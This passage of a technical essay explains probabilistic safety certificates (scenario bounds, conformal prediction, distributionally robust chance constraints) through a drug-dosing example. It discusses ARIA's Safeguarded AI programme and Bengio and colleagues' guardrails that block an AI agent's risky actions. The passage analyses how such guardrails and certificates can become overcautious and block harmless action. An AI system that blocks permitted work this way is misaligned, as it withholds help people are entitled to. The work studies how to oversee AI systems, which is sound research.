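$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{N-j}=\beta ,$$

which allows 55 failures in 10,000 tests at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$.

The drawback is that the test cases can't also be used to train the policy. A hospital that keeps 1,375 of its 2,000 patient records for testing has only 625 left for training. If the policy fails, the hospital can't simply adjust it and rerun the same tests.

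*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of this kind during a simulated drone race. A learned policy steers one drone past an opponent and through a gate without touching either. When the drone leaves the region already certified, the system draws 158 starting states from a ball at the edge of that region and simulates the learned policy from each. If any simulation fails, the system shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws a new batch. It treats the policy as safe inside the ball only after a whole batch has passed.

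Smith and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=10\%$ and $\beta=0.1\%$ and used the simple scenario formula to set the number of samples at 158. If the ball is fixed before the final batch is drawn, 66 passes are enough for these values, and 158 passes certify a risk of at most 4.3%. But the system may try several balls, and ten tries can raise the total probability of a false certificate to $10\beta$.

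In 500 simulated races, the combined system succeeded more often than the controllers Smith and colleagues compared it with. The certificate applies only to states drawn at random from the ball, which need not resemble the states the drone reaches in flight. In a timing test of 50 flights, a fallback controller with no certificate was active in 38% of the time steps.

### Thresholds from held-out scores

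A pass-or-fail test can only accept or reject a finished policy. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to adjust the policy's safety margin instead.

Suppose a neural network predicts each patient's sensitivity from a blood test. For $m$ patients who took no part in the training, the system records a score, the true sensitivity minus the prediction. It then chooses a margin $R$ and gives each new patient the dose

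$$x=\frac{1}{\text{prediction}+R},$$

which is safe whenever the patient's score is at most $R$. With a margin of 1, a patient with a predicted sensitivity of 0.5 gets a dose of 0.67, and one with a predicted sensitivity of 6 gets 0.14. A good network needs only a small margin. A poor one needs a larger margin, which lowers every dose, but the guarantee is the same.

The margin is the score in position $\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(m+1)\rceil$ when the $m$ held-out scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Before anyone looks at the scores, a new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds however complex the network is, because only the margin depends on the held-out data.

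In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show that conformal prediction is a scenario program with one variable. The program finds the smallest $R$ that is at least as large as every score, after discarding the $r$ highest. They also prove that if the score is the value of the constraint function at the scenario solution, conformal prediction reproduces the scenario approach's bound of $d/(m+1)$ on the average violation probability for fully supported problems.

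The scenario view makes it clear what the usual conformal guarantee leaves out. The average violation probability, over all the sets of patients that the system might have held out, is

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{r+1}{m+1}.$$

With 10,000 patients and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the system can discard the 99 highest scores. But in almost half of such samples, the actual violation probability is slightly above 1%. If the hospital wants the 1% limit to hold for its own sample, with $\beta$ at one in a million, it can discard only 55 scores. The number was the same when the system chose a single dose for everyone, because the scenario program is the same.

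### Training and certifying on the same data

Developers can avoid setting data aside if the training algorithm relies on only a small part of it. Learning theorists call an algorithm a compression scheme if they can rebuild its output from a subset of the training examples, an idea that goes back to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, 2014) showed that guarantees for scenario programs follow from this property. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) gave the sharper bound with the coin tosses for schemes with a stability property called preference, which means that deleting any examples outside the chosen subset doesn't change which subset the scheme picks.

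*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that improving this bound requires assuming more than preference. It gives an example in which the probability of a false certificate is arbitrarily close to $\beta$. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) shows that the risk exceeds $k/N$ by at most a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Estimates of a fixed policy's failure rate converge at the same rate, so also using the data for training doesn't slow the convergence.

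Neural networks normally depend on all their training data, and according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), deep networks had no compression scheme until recently. An algorithm called Pick-to-Learn supplies one by wrapping a loop around whatever training method the developer prefers:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set.
2. Test the policy on every case outside the training set.
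3. If any case fails, add the worst failure to the training set, retrain and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and count the cases in the training set.

The count replaces $k$ in the bound, so a network with a million parameters can get a strong certificate if it learns to handle thousands of cases from a few dozen. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds only if the policy makes no errors on the remaining cases. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by adding the remaining failures to the count, so a developer can stop early and accept a weaker bound.

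For a neural controller, each case is a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances, and the controller fails if the resulting cost exceeds a limit. Retraining after every added case takes less computation than one might expect, because the early training sets are tiny and each round can start from the previous network.

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with held-out testing and conformal prediction on a standard problem in reachability analysis, the study of where a system can end up. The system was a Duffing oscillator, a simple model of a driven vibration that is very sensitive to its starting state. Each method used 2,000 simulated end states to construct a region meant to contain nearly all future end states, and smaller regions are more useful. The researchers used 200 of the states to initialize Pick-to-Learn and set $\beta=1\%$.

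Over 20,000 repetitions, Pick-to-Learn's certified upper bound on the share of new end states falling outside its region averaged 3.4%. By the formula, this bound corresponds to a training set of about 37 of the remaining 1,800 states. The other two methods were tuned to match the bound as closely as possible, using the best of nine ways of splitting the data. The typical region had an area of 0.36 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 with each of the others. This reduction of just over a tenth is useful but modest, and held-out testing is much simpler to run and audit.

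### Convex certificates for a system in motion

Another way to recover the convex theorem is to leave the system as it is and search for a convex description of its safety. A stochastic barrier function $B$ assigns a nonnegative number to every state of a system. It is at most $\gamma$ in every starting state and at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, its expected value rises by at most $c$ in one time step. The probability that the system becomes unsafe within $T$ steps is then at most

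$$\gamma+cT .$$

The difficulty is that checking the expected value requires the distribution of the noise that disturbs the system. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design*, replace this condition with a chance constraint. They cap $B$ at a maximum $M$ and require that, for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the possible noise,

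$$B(\text{next state})+\nu\le B(\text{current state})+c,\qquad \nu=\frac{\varepsilon M}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The small margin $\nu$ makes up for the rare cases in which $B$ jumps to its maximum. With sampled noise, the search for $B$ then becomes a linear program if the system's dynamics are known and piecewise linear. The convex theorem applies, with $d$ equal to the number of parameters in $B$ plus two. Making $\beta$ very small therefore requires few additional samples, whereas in earlier data-driven methods for barrier functions the required sample size grew in proportion to $1/\beta$.

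The margin also limits how strong the certificate can be. $B$ can't fall any further from its lowest point, which is in the safe region, so $c$ must be at least $\nu$. Since $M$ is at least 1, the certified failure probability over $T$ steps can't be lower than about $T\varepsilon$. Certifying a failure probability of 1% over 100 steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ or less, which takes many noise samples.

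## Bounding the probability for every plausible world model

A chance constraint can fail badly when the assumed distribution is wrong. A worst-case rule needs no distribution, but it may leave only a dose of zero. A mixed approach collects the distributions that might be the true one and limits the violation probability under each of them. If $\mathcal A$ is this ambiguity set, the requirement is

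$$\sup_{\mathbb P\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbb P\{f(x,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon .$$

Nemirovski calls this an ambiguous chance constraint. The more common name today is a distributionally robust chance constraint.

Both older rules are extreme cases of this formula. If $\mathcal A$ contains a single distribution, the formula is an ordinary chance constraint. If $\mathcal A$ contains every distribution on the uncertainty set, it includes those that put all their probability on one value of $\delta$. A decision that is unsafe for any value then has a violation probability of 1 under one of these distributions, so the formula allows only decisions that are safe for every value, as the worst-case rule does.

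Suppose a doctor is sure that sensitivity is exponential but knows only that its mean lies between 1 and 2. The ambiguity set is infinite, but the highest mean gives the highest risk at every dose, so the doctor needs to check only a mean of 2. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the condition $e^{-1/(2x)}\le 0.01$ limits the dose to about 0.109, half the limit for a known mean of 1.

The probability bound for ellipsoidal sets was already of this kind, because it holds for all independent deviations with mean zero between $-1$ and 1. Nemirovski also covers the case where the means are uncertain. If the mean of each $\delta_j$ can lie anywhere between $-m_j$ and $m_j$, a sufficient condition is

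$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\sum_j m_j\hat a_j|x_j|+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\hat a_jx_j)^2}\le b .$$

The term with $m_j$ accounts for the worst possible means, and the term with the logarithm accounts for random variation around them. For 200 coefficients that could each add 1, with means up to 0.1 and a risk of one in a million, the safety margin is $20+74=94$, compared with 200 for full worst-case protection.

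### The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system by four mathematical objects:

- The policy $\pi$ chooses the AI's next action, possibly at random, from everything it has observed and done so far.
- The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
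- The safety specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- The verifier computes or estimates that number, and can return a range instead of a single value.

The system qualifies if the number the verifier returns lies in a permissible set. The definition doesn't specify what the number measures or which values are permissible. If the number is the largest violation probability that the world model allows, and the permissible values run from 0 to $\varepsilon$, the definition becomes a distributionally robust chance constraint.

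A world model that returns a set of probability distributions can include Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can attach probabilities to. For example, if the uncertainty is about how a patient might misuse a drug, the set would contain a distribution of outcomes for each form of misuse.

The first thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme asks for the same combination. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family $I$ of plausible starting conditions $C$:

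$$\mathbb P\{\text{the course of events is unsafe}\mid C\}\le p\%\quad\text{for every } C\in I .$$

Dalrymple contrasts this with evaluations that estimate how often a model misbehaves on a finite set of test questions. A system with an average failure rate of 1% over 1,000 conditions could still fail every time in ten of them, whereas a bound that holds for every condition rules this out.

Neither of these proposals gives letting the AI do something useful as a reason for using probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues present a bound on the probability of failure as a weaker alternative for cases where nobody can prove that the system always meets its specification. They also want specifications to reflect the level of risk that a society has agreed to accept.

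The argument that a worst-case rule would leave the AI doing nothing, and that a probability bound would fix this, is an inference from the mathematics, not an argument Dalrymple makes. Dalrymple does write that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives", and the thesis's case for international cooperation assumes that safeguarded systems can deliver more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI.

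### Where sampled certificates rank

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The levels in between start with ad hoc testing and move up to methods that would eventually cover every input if they ran forever. Strong guarantees, in their view, require one of the top three levels:

- At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and state how much it has left uncovered.
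- At level 9, it gives a sound bound, which the true probability of failure never exceeds. A proof that the probability is zero also counts.
- At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

A scenario certificate fits best at level 8. It bounds the violation probability after $N$ samples, but this bound can be false with probability up to $\beta$. Level 9 requires a bound that always holds relative to the world model.

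If the system includes the sampling, the overall probability that it draws its sample, chooses a dose and then harms the next patient is at most $\varepsilon+\beta$. Someone could argue for level 9 on this basis, but the bound describes the procedure before the sample is drawn. A regulator who has to approve one particular dose would still face the possibility that the sample was misleading.

In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple accepts levels 7 to 9. One option is to combine probabilistic reasoning with an adversarial search over the quantities that have no probabilities, which is again a worst case over distributions. The revision also considers certificates from randomized algorithms that are "probably approximately correct", a learning theory term for results that are close to the truth with high probability. The checker of such a certificate confirms that the random numbers came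 from a public source, which would stop a developer from drawing 1,000 samples and presenting the most convenient one.

### Knowing only the mean and variance

Suppose the doctor knows that sensitivity has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ but nothing about the shape of its distribution. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with that mean and variance. To bound the probability that $\delta$ exceeds $\mu$ by at least $s$, add any $a\ge0$ to both sides and apply Markov's inequality to the squares:

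$$\mathbb P\{\delta-\mu\ge s\}\le\frac{\mathbb E[(\delta-\mu+a)^2]}{(s+a)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+a^2}{(s+a)^2}.$$

The best choice is $a=\sigma^2/s$, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

$$\mathbb P\{\delta-\mu\ge s\}\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

A dose $x$ is unsafe when $\delta>1/x$, so $s=1/x-\mu$. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$x=\frac{1}{\mu+\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}} .$$

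With mean 1, variance 1 and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the dose is $1/(1+9.95)\approx0.091$. No higher dose is possible, because the set contains a distribution in which 1% of patients have a sensitivity of 10.95 and the rest have 0.90. The exponential distribution with mean 1 also has variance 1, so not knowing the distribution's shape reduces the dose from 0.217 to 0.091.

For a linear constraint, the safety margin is $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. At a risk of 1%, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian, so a lift for ten people would have to hold 1,222 kg instead of 860 kg. At a risk of one in a billion, the margin is about 31,600 standard deviations and the lift would have to hold about 1,500 tonnes, because the mean and variance barely limit how likely extremely rare events are.

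In practice, people have to estimate the mean and variance too. *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models* (2024) therefore uses a set in which the mean can lie anywhere in a band and the variance can be up to a chosen multiple of its estimate. If the mean in the dosing example could be as high as 1.1 and the variance as high as 1.2, the dose would fall only slightly further, to 0.083.

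### When doubt uses up the whole risk level

A doctor may instead have a full model that could be somewhat wrong. One measure of the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\hat V(x)$ be the violation probability under the model, and let the ambiguity set contain every distribution within a distance $\theta$ of it. The true violation probability can then be at most $\theta$ higher. Some distribution in the set reaches this limit by moving a share $\theta$ of the probability from safe cases to unsafe ones. As long as some cases are unsafe and the sum is at most 1,

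$$\sup_{\mathbb P\in\mathcal A}V(x)=\hat V(x)+\theta ,$$

and the robust constraint is $\hat V(x)\le\varepsilon-\theta$. With the exponential model, the dose is

$$x=\frac{1}{\ln\big(1/(\varepsilon-\theta)\big)} .$$

At $\varepsilon=1\%$, a possible error of $\theta=0.5\%$ reduces the dose from 0.217 to 0.189, and $\theta=0.9\%$ reduces it to 0.145. At $\theta=1\%$, the remaining risk level is zero. Every positive dose has some risk under the exponential model, so the chance constraint again allows only the do-nothing solution, $x=0$. The same is true for any larger $\theta$.

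Peter Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, helps to explain why. In this model, a share of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, relates it to total variation sets. Suppose one patient in 100 belongs to a group about which the doctor knows nothing. Everyone in that group might be too sensitive for any positive dose, which would use up the allowed 1%. If the doctor knew that nobody's sensitivity exceeded $D$, the dose would fall to the worst-case dose $1/D$ instead of zero. Once doubt about the model reaches the risk level, the robust chance constraint is in effect a worst-case rule.

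Small errors in a world model can use up nearly all of a 1% risk level. A mean estimated from 1,375 patients is typically off by about 2.7%, and for an exponential model this error alone gives a total variation distance of 0.98%. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation for a policy proved safe relative to a world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\theta$ at each step, the policy is safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\theta)^n$. An error probability of 0.01% per step therefore uses up practically all of a 1% risk level within 100 steps.

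Total variation can also exaggerate the danger. If sensitivity is exponential with a true mean of 1.1 instead of 1, the distance is 3.5%, and a robust constraint at $\varepsilon=1\%$ would forbid any treatment, even though the original dose of 0.217 harms only 1.5% of patients. The constraint is so restrictive because the set of distributions within that distance includes some in which 3.5% of patients are arbitrarily sensitive. Someone who is confident about the distribution's general shape has no reason to include those.

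### Doubts that leave room to act

Other ambiguity sets limit how the error can be distributed. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, study one that limits the likelihood ratio, so that no event can be more than $M$ times as likely as under the model. They point out that the decision-maker then only has to replace $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/M$. With $M=2$, the dose at $\varepsilon=1\%$ is again 0.189. At a risk of one in a million it is still 0.069, compared with 0.072 for a model known to be exact.

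Adjusting the risk level also works for many other ambiguity sets. According to *Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programming with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2020), it works for the whole family of $\phi$-divergences, which includes total variation. But the adjusted level can be zero. Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions with means from $-1$ to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each measure of distance, they found the smallest ambiguity set around a normal model that contained all 25. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, the adjusted risk level was 0.49% for the likelihood-ratio set and zero for total variation and two other common measures.

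The likelihood ratio also has a drawback, because the model must have the heaviest tail of all the plausible distributions. If the model is exponential with mean 1, no finite $M$ covers an exponential distribution with mean 2, since the ratio grows without limit as sensitivity rises. The doctor would have to start from the model with mean 2. With $M=2$, this covers every exponential mean from 1 to 2, but the dose falls to 0.094.

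The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. In the dosing example, it is the smallest average change in patients' sensitivities that would turn one distribution into the other. To push the violation probability above $\varepsilon$, an adversary would have to move more than a share $\varepsilon$ of patients into the unsafe range, and would start with those closest to it. If the ambiguity set has radius $\rho$, the robust constraint therefore holds when

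$$\text{average distance to danger among the closest share } \varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

Under the exponential model with $\varepsilon=1\%$, the closest patients are those with a sensitivity above $\ln 100\approx4.61$. Let $h=1/x-\ln 100$ be the gap between this value and the highest safe sensitivity. The average distance is $h-1+e^{-h}$. For $\rho=0.01$, this average must be at least 1, which gives $h\approx1.84$ and a dose of 0.155. Even with $\rho=1$, as large as the mean, the dose is still positive, at about 0.009, because moving probability to extreme sensitivities uses up more of the allowed distance.

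The next table compares these forms of doubt.

| What the doctor assumes about sensitivity | Dose at $\varepsilon=1\%$ | Dose at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.217 | 0.072 |
| Within 0.5% of that model in total variation | 0.189 | 0 |
| No event more than twice as likely as in that model | 0.189 | 0.069 |
| Within a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 of that model | 0.155 | 0.0001 |
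| Exponential with a mean between 1 and 2 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Mean 1 and variance 1, with unknown shape | 0.091 | 0.001 |

If patients need a dose of at least 0.2, only the exact model at $\varepsilon=1\%$ permits treatment. The type of doubt matters far more at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ than at 1%. Two doses stay within about a factor of two of the exact model's, and both depend on a strong assumption about the tail, where data is scarcest.

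Computation also affects the choice. Heinlein and colleagues note that there is no simple adjustment of the risk level for the Wasserstein distance, and that even linear constraints can lead to mixed-integer problems, which are harder to solve. But a Wasserstein set can be centred directly on a sample. Total variation doesn't work for this because the total variation distance between a finite sample and any continuous distribution is 1.

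Nobody had a general way to apply the scenario approach when the distribution was uncertain, which Nemirovski considered a serious drawback. The adjusted risk levels of Heinlein and colleagues solve this for some sets of distributions. The decision-maker draws scenarios from the model but calculates $N$ from the adjusted level. For a single dose with $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\beta$ at one in a million and $M=2$, this takes 2,757 scenarios, compared with 1,375 without the adjustment. With a total variation error of 0.9% instead of $M=2$, it takes 13,809, and with an error of 1% no number is enough.

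They tested the method on a simulated controller that planned with 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square. The actual disturbances came only from the square's four corner regions, which made some events four times as likely as the controller assumed. Over 800 repetitions, the predicted bounds were slightly too cautious but matched the pattern of violations well. This confirms the calculation when $M$ is known, but $M$ is usually unknown in a real deployment.

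### Baselines and tolerances

A specification can also permit more actions by changing which harms it counts. The example in Ammann's May 2026 thesis, like Dalrymple's earlier one, uses a do-nothing baseline, so it counts only harm that inaction would have avoided. To check it, the verifier compares the AI's action with inaction in each possible case, keeping all the unknowns the same.

Suppose the untreated disease would harm a share $u$ of patients, whatever their sensitivity. Only the other patients can count as victims of the treatment, so the constraint becomes

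$$(1-u)\,V(x)\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $u=50\%$, the treatment may be unsafe for 2% of all patients. Under the exponential model, the dose then rises from 0.217 to 0.256. If the disease would harm 90% of untreated patients, the dose is 0.434.

The baseline determines which harms count, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the maximum probability allowed for them. If the doctor keeps the baseline but sets $\varepsilon$ to zero, only $x=0$ satisfies the constraint, provided some patients would have been fine without treatment. If the doctor keeps $\varepsilon=1\%$ but counts all harm, including harm from the disease, $x=0$ violates the constraint whenever the disease harms more than 1% of untreated patients. The do-nothing baseline therefore guarantees that $x=0$ is a solution, and a positive tolerance can also allow a useful one.

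Under this baseline, causing harm counts as worse than allowing it. With the limit of $10^{-4}$ from the first thesis, a treatment that saves 900 of every 1,000 patients would fail if it harmed one in 5,000 who would otherwise have been well. The limit also applies to the probability that the AI harms anyone. If the system treats 1,000 patients, the union bound allows a probability of harm of about $10^{-7}$ for each patient. Under the exponential model, with no adjustment for the disease, this corresponds to a dose of 0.062.

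Checking such a specification requires a world model. Sampled patient records aren't enough to certify it, because no hospital can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Dalrymple's revised thesis also points to research on regret, which compares a decision with the best available alternative instead of with inaction. With that baseline, doing nothing scores badly whenever treatment would have helped.

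### How Safeguarded AI has changed

The programme originally planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning effort to build a learned controller that had proven probabilistic safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers, at least in simulation. This would have directly tested whether such bounds are compatible with useful action.

ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the effort was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann's thesis adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

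Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. According to ARIA's programme page, the agency dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects in that area will run to completion. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

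Ammann still wants the tools to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and to extend from ordinary probabilistic models to imprecise ones, which can use sets of distributions. But the programme is starting with software, where a worst-case proof is most likely to succeed without ruling out useful behaviour.

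## Does accepting a small risk restore useful action?

With ARIA's direct test cancelled, the evidence on this question comes from smaller experiments with simulated agents, drones and power grids.

### A guardrail built on the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. The true probability of harm depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows. The guardrail therefore assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as data arrive.

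The paper explains the idea with a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. A majority vote can go wrong, because the others may outvote that member. But the highest harm probability that any member predicts can't be lower than the correct one. The drawback is that a single alarmist can block everything, so the guardrail drops theories with too little support. It ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data $D$, and keeps theory $i$ if

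$$P(i\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{j\le i}P(j\mid D).$$

A cut-off $\alpha$ of 1 keeps only the most probable theory, and smaller values keep more. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold $C$ under any theory it keeps. This threshold corresponds to the risk level $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee holds if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true theory then stays in the set at every step, so the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true one. The proof relies on the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability not rising on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, a form of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, there is at most a $\beta$ chance that this posterior ever falls below $\beta$ times the prior. The list of theories must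 include the true one, but the data don't have to be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine that can explode. The agent has ten actions, each with ten features that are either on or off. An action's average reward is the number of its active features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If the reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The actions with the highest average reward are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten actions.

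Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost everything, even at larger values of $C$, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at $C=0.1$ the agent began to lose reward because so many episodes ended early. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions at this threshold. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

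For moderate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averages the harm probability over all theories. But the proof covers only very small values. The $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden lists start out equally likely, so a guarantee with $\beta=5\%$ requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the formula gives no guarantee. In practice, the guardrail's estimates of harm were too high more often than the formula requires, which is safer than being too low. But with large $\alpha$, they were usually too low for actions whose true risk was 50%.

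### Why a larger risk level may not be enough

The first step of an episode shows why raising $C$ did so little. By the paper's definition, the explosion limit is a reward of about 4.1. With $\alpha$ small enough for the guarantee, the guardrail starts by keeping all 1,024 theories. If an action has five active features and all five give reward, its average reward is 5 and it causes an explosion with probability 81%. The guardrail uses that 81%, even though the average probability over all the theories is only 14%.

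At $C=1\%$, the guardrail therefore permits only actions with at most one active feature, and about 10% of episodes have such an action. At $C=10\%$, it also permits actions with two active features, and about 43% of episodes have an action the agent can start with. Accepting ten times the risk lets the agent act more often, but the actions it gains have an average reward of at most 2, while the best action typically yields about 4. The agent also learns nothing from these actions about the features they lack, so it gathers little of the evidence that would rule theories out.

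The difference between the two settings is clearer in the dosing example. Suppose the system assigns 90% probability to the exponential model with mean 1, 9% to the exponential model with mean 2, and 1% to the power law.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Dose at $\varepsilon=1\%$ | Dose at $\varepsilon=5\%$ | Risk level needed for a dose of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mean 1 | 0.217 | 0.334 | 0.67% |
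| 0.05 | Mean 1 and mean 2 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 8.2% |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

If patients need a dose of at least 0.2, a system with $\alpha=0.05$ can't treat anyone, whether the accepted risk is 1% or 5%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes treatment possible, but only because the system then ignores a theory with a 9% chance of being true. Averaging the risk over the three theories is a compromise. The average at a dose of 0.2 is about 1.5%, but the risk is 8.2% if the mean is 2. The breadth of the doubt about the model can matter more than the accepted risk, as with total variation sets, where that doubt can account for all of the accepted risk.

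Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and nobody has bounded how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, describes a guardrail that blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with withholding it. The guardrail uses a harm estimate averaged over theories instead of the highest plausible one, which should make it less prone to overcaution. If the threshold is a doubling of the odds, a risk of one in a million can rise to almost two in a million, and a risk of 50% can rise to almost 67%. But the paper assumes that withholding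 is the conservative choice, and says that situations where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. Its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but does not limit how often the guardrail withholds harmless answers.

### More samples at the same risk level

In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) planned flights for a simulated drone that had to reach a goal through turbulence without entering unsafe areas. They required a success probability of at least 75%, accepting a risk of failure of up to 25%. The distribution of the turbulence was unknown, so they planned using only samples of its effects.

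The drone's possible positions and speeds were divided into 25,515 regions. For each action, the planner counted how many samples would carry the drone into each region, and the scenario approach turned each count into an interval for the true probability. The planner then looked for the policy with the highest probability of success under the least favourable probabilities in these intervals. It started with 25 samples and, if the result was below 75%, doubled the number and tried again, stopping at 12,800.

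The guarantee reached 75% only with 3,200 samples. A simplified plan shows why so many can be necessary. Suppose the plan has 64 moves, and every sample of every move ends in the intended region. With $\beta=1\%$ for each interval, the formula certifies that a single move succeeds with probability at least

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

| Samples | Certified success, one move | Certified success, 64 moves |
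|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71% | almost 0 |
| 400 | 97.2% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 99.2% | 60% |
| 3,200 | 99.6% | 77% |
| 12,800 | 99.9% | 93% |

An operator with 400 samples would have to accept an 84% risk of failure before this plan could go ahead. With 3,200 samples, a limit of 25% is enough, even though the drone and the weather are the same.

Badings and colleagues also tried a planner that treated the sample frequencies as exact probabilities. It predicted much higher success rates than its controllers achieved in 10,000 simulated flights. The planner with intervals did not overestimate its success rates in these tests. It chose a short, narrow route in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. With a probability limit, the drone can thus take a detour in conditions where a stricter rule might have kept it on the ground.

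The overall confidence in the drone's certificate is less clear, because the union bound gives none when $\beta=1\%$ for each of many thousands of intervals. The journal version, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), corrects for this in an example where a satellite must dock with another while avoiding a third. An overall confidence of 95% required a $\beta$ of about $8\times10^{-9}$ for each interval. The certified success probability was 56%, while simulations gave 74%. An operator who required 70% would have rejected a controller that met the requirement in simulation.

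The journal version also distinguishes a lack of data from a task that the planner can't do. If the required probability lies between the planner's lower and upper bounds, the algorithm collects more samples. If the upper bound is below the required probability, the algorithm returns "Unsatisfiable", and the operator has to relax the requirement or change the controller or its model.

In a scenario program, by contrast, more samples make the decision more cautious. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) considers a path past two obstacles whose positions are uncertain. No path avoids every possible position, so the worst-case problem typically has no solution. The scenario program can still find a path that avoids all the positions in a sample of 20, so accepting some risk clearly restores action here. Berger and Jungers adjust the sample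 size as the planner repeats the task, to avoid drawing more samples than the accepted risk requires. Their method has to measure the risk of each path, which may itself take further samples.

### The cost of a low risk in a power grid

Grid operators decide how much each power station should generate over the next 15 minutes to an hour, without knowing exactly how much wind power there will be. An unexpected change in the wind can overload a transmission line. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2012) limits the probability of overload for each line. In a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,746 nodes and 18 wind farms supplying 20% of the power, the largest overload probability was 200 times smaller than under the standard method, and the cost was less than 1% higher.

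The standard method doesn't protect against uncertainty in this way, so the comparison shows that a large reduction in risk can be cheap. It doesn't show how much an operator would gain by moving from a worst-case rule to a chance constraint. The earlier investment example comes closer to showing that, because its worst-case investor kept everything in cash.

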